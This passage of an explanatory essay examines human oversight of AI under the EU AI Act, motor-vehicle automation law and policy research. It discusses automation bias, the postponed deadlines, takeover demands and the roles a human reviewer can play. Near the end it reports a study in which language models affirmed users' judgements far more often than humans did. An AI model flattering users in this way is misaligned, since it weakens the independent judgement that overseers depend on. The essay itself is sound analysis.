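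Self-control, which in this theory means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through, is harder still. People can lose it through no fault of their own. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind will wander. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could include breaks and a smaller workload, but the article doesn't specify either.

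The duty about automation bias assumes that being aware of the bias helps overseers resist it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. But a 2008 experiment that Sterz and colleagues cite suggests that people get better at spotting a system's errors if their training exposes them to some. If so, letting the recruiter practise on applications that the software has scored wrongly should help more than a paragraph in the manual about bias.

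The law does least about overseers' intentions. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that directly addresses them. It regulates what people do rather than why, although its heavy penalties give companies a reason to comply. Even a well-meaning recruiter may have conflicting aims. Their manager wants the most promising candidates, but correcting an unfair score means inviting someone who looks less promising on the screen. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers can't stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

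Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An overseer is therefore effective if they are responsible for reducing the risk and also intend to reduce it. This is a problem for any law that relies on an overseer, because a company can appoint a recruiter who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to protect the sailor. That recruiter wouldn't deserve the blame for failing to.

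The theory works better as a checklist than as a test. It requires people to have "sufficient" knowledge, meaning enough to achieve their aims. If the recruiter misses the sailor, an investigator could always conclude that the recruiter's knowledge was insufficient. Flach found the same circularity in explanations based on situation awareness. Sterz and colleagues leave the terms vague on purpose because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge, but someone still has to set the amount for each job before anything goes wrong.

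### Two people instead of one

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum can be exempt if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, although a false match there can deprive someone of their freedom.

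A second reviewer who copies the first adds little protection, just like a ferry operator who copies the software's labels. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so reviewers who see the same high-confidence score may make the same mistake even if they don't speak to each other.

### Later dates and a draft standard

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms that the deployer's duties follow the same timetable. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national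 enforcement authorities were late.

Some systems may avoid the duties for longer. If the provider of the hiring software sells its first copy before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The amending law also softened the duty on companies to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, which covers all AI systems. Companies must now "support the development" of that knowledge, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement of competence for overseers of high-risk systems.

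A technical standard is supposed to turn Article 14 into requirements engineers can follow. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, announced an exceptional measure to speed up their work on standards for the Act. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft standard on human oversight, came out on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October.

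The draft is closer to human factors research than the Act is. It has separate clauses on the time available to react, on overloaded overseers and on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It also covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 only requires that people can stay aware of it. For the two-person check, it includes ways to keep the reviewers independent. It treats reviewing decisions afterwards as a form of oversight, alongside continuous monitoring and responding to alerts. A later review would work for the recruiter, who can still invite the sailor next week, but it would come too late for the man in the sailing boat.

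Companies that follow the final standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. The presumption can fail because a court may still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, ranging from a simple checklist to expensive trials with real overseers. A trial is needed to find out how many wrong scores the recruiter overrides, because a checklist can confirm only details such as whether they have an override button and a training certificate.

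### Drivers who may look away

Road law, by contrast, assumes that the driver may not be watching. The UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets international requirements for cars that keep their lane and control their speed by themselves, mostly on motorways. It allows the driver to do other things while the system drives, so it has to provide for someone who has lost track of the road. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour, as GlobalAutoRegs records, and added rules for changing lanes.

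When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and immediately suspends any built-in display the driver was using for something else. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Unless there has been a serious failure, it must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to do so, and at 130 kilometres per hour it travels about 360 metres in that time. The regulation therefore doesn't rely on every driver taking over in time.

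A ten-second warning is longer than the one that led to the safest takeovers in experiments, but shorter than the one that left drivers most aware of the situation. Drivers can also take over before the ten seconds are up. The car hands over control if they are holding the wheel and seem attentive, judging by signs such as whether they are looking at the road. They can meet both conditions within two or three seconds, before they have worked out which of the surrounding cars matter. The regulation therefore protects drivers who respond too slowly better than those who respond before they understand the situation.

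Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised vehicle is a "user-in-charge" while the vehicle drives itself. Prosecutors generally can't charge them with offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. Instead, a company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the driving. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car has insurance.

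Under the Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. So the protection wouldn't cover someone in the position of the Uber test driver in Arizona, whose job was to watch, or a Tesla driver who has to supervise Autopilot. The Act also restricts advertising that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself when it can't, which might have helped some of the confused Autopilot users.

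The British Act requires a transition period long enough for the person to prepare to take control, but doesn't set a specific length. The vehicle must drive safely until the period ends and deal safely with a person who never responds. The person's immunity ends with the period, whether or not they are ready to take control, so whoever authorises the vehicle has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

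The two approaches differ most over mistakes that the machine doesn't detect. If a self-driving car fails to notice a motorcyclist, it issues no transition demand, and British law holds the company responsible rather than expecting the user-in-charge to intervene. Under the EU's AI Act, catching such mistakes is a large part of the overseer's purpose. The British approach fits the evidence on people who monitor reliable machines better, but it suits only systems safe enough to run without a monitor.

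### Does requiring oversight protect people?

Governments have adopted human oversight much faster than they have tested it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American software. One kind predicts reoffending, and the other screens reports of child neglect.

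The documents took three approaches. Some restricted decisions made entirely by a machine, as European data protection law does. Others stressed that officials should use their own discretion. The most demanding required meaningful human involvement. For example, a Washington State law allows government agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

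Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, they assume that people can oversee algorithms, although the great majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person who checks it. If the check fails, the vendor and the agency can blame that person, usually a junior employee, who then becomes a moral crumple zone. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns that British and EU law favours certain arrangements that can fail for reasons outside the human's control.

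A reviewer can also make decisions worse. Suppose a benefits agency's software gets 50 out of 1,000 claims wrong. A caseworker who reviews them all corrects 15 of the errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19 new errors. The agency ends up with 54 wrong decisions while believing that the review reduces errors. It would discover the increase only by testing the caseworker and the software together.

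Green proposes that agencies do this before they adopt the software. In the first stage, an agency would have to provide a written justification for using an algorithm at all, and evidence that the planned oversight works. If the algorithm violates basic rights or doesn't suit the decision, adding an overseer wouldn't make it acceptable. In the second stage, the agency would publish its case, and could use the algorithm only if it was approved after public review.

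The first stage seems clearly right, and it would have forced many of the 41 policies to rest on evidence. How well the second would work depends on who does the reviewing. A public meeting is a reasonable place to decide whether a city should use computers to predict child neglect, but a poor place to judge whether a trial included enough caseworkers. Green found his documents through targeted searches, so they don't show how common each approach is among all such policies. That matters little for his argument, because the assumption he criticises appears in some of the most influential laws.

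Some evidence suggests that people can catch a tool's mistakes. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied one of the tools in Green's survey, which helps call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval.

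Unlike many overseers, these workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had almost nothing to compare the system's label with. So Green's evidence is a good reason to doubt untested oversight, but not to conclude that people can never do it.

### What is the person there for?

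To test oversight, an agency must know what the overseer is supposed to achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often haven't decided this. Lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They see that an algorithm is bad at something people do well, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. But the combination creates problems that neither the person nor the algorithm has alone, such as automation bias.

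Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop might serve. The recruiter could have any of them, and they require quite different things:

| Role | What the recruiter would do | What they would mainly need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong, unsuitable or biased scores | Independent evidence about each applicant |
| Resilience | Keep hiring going if the software fails | Practice at hiring without it |
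| Justificatory | Give applicants reasons for a decision | An accurate account of how it came about |
| Dignitary | Treat applicants as people rather than data | Time and courtesy |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Enough control to answer fairly |
| Stand-in | Show that a person was involved | Little more than being there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to take time |
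| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might have replaced | A contract |
| Interface | Help applicants deal with the system | Knowledge of how people use it |

Most experiments on automation concern the corrective and resilience roles, which depend heavily on awareness and skill. A recruiter who often misses the software's mistakes could still treat a rejected applicant kindly or slow down a hasty process. The danger is that a company will describe the role as corrective but staff it as a stand-in. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should choose the role openly and then regulate the whole system, including its design, staffing and organisation. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this well, and the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act as a bad example.

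The variety of roles is also the best argument for keeping a person in the loop even when they are bad at catching errors. European data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a human intervene, to put their side and to contest the decision. If the sailor complains, the recruiter learns which score to doubt and what the software missed, and no longer has to find one unfair decision among hundreds. Handling an appeal requires much less vigilance than routine monitoring, but appeals only help people who know that the software affected them and are willing to complain.

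An appeal also requires someone with the authority to change the result. Without a named person, the sailor may get an automatic reply confirming that the system processed her application correctly. She may value a hearing even if the decision stands. A company can have both human reviewers and better software. A recruiter who catches one unfair score in fifty helps, as long as they introduce few errors of their own and nobody uses their presence to excuse selling or buying a worse system.

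### The people around the overseer

Laws mostly describe oversight as a relationship between one person and one machine. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends at least as much on relationships between people. In this view, a recruiter's expertise develops as they discuss difficult cases with colleagues, and it can weaken if they stop.

AI may discourage these conversations. A confident score makes asking a colleague seem less necessary, and chatbots can make people less used to disagreement. Banks cites a recent study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users trusted and preferred the models that affirmed them. A recruiter who asks a chatbot whether the low score seems fair may get agreement, where a colleague would have asked what the sailor had been doing for those two years.

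Overseers also need contact with developers. The recruiter can see that career breaks cause trouble but needs the developers to retrain the software, and they may never have hired a deckhand. Article 26 establishes some of this contact by requiring the ferry company to report risks and serious incidents to the provider. It doesn't require the provider to visit the office, watch how recruiters use the scores, or ask why they override them, although many small overrides may reveal a flaw long before a serious incident does.

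Applicants, the third group Banks includes, know things about their own lives that neither the recruiter nor the software has access to, so the sailor's complaint also gives the company information about the system. If the company treats it only as a dispute about one job, the next carer will get the same low score.

Research on professional expertise supports Banks's theory, but Banks did not run a trial in which overseers talked to each other more. Colleagues can also share a mistake, as crews do when they agree on a false picture. Still, the cases of the isolated Patriot crew and the tutors without an agreed standard fit the theory. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. The recruiter's ability to do what the law asks may depend on whether the company's "necessary support"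 includes an hour a week to discuss doubtful scores with someone who is free to disagree.
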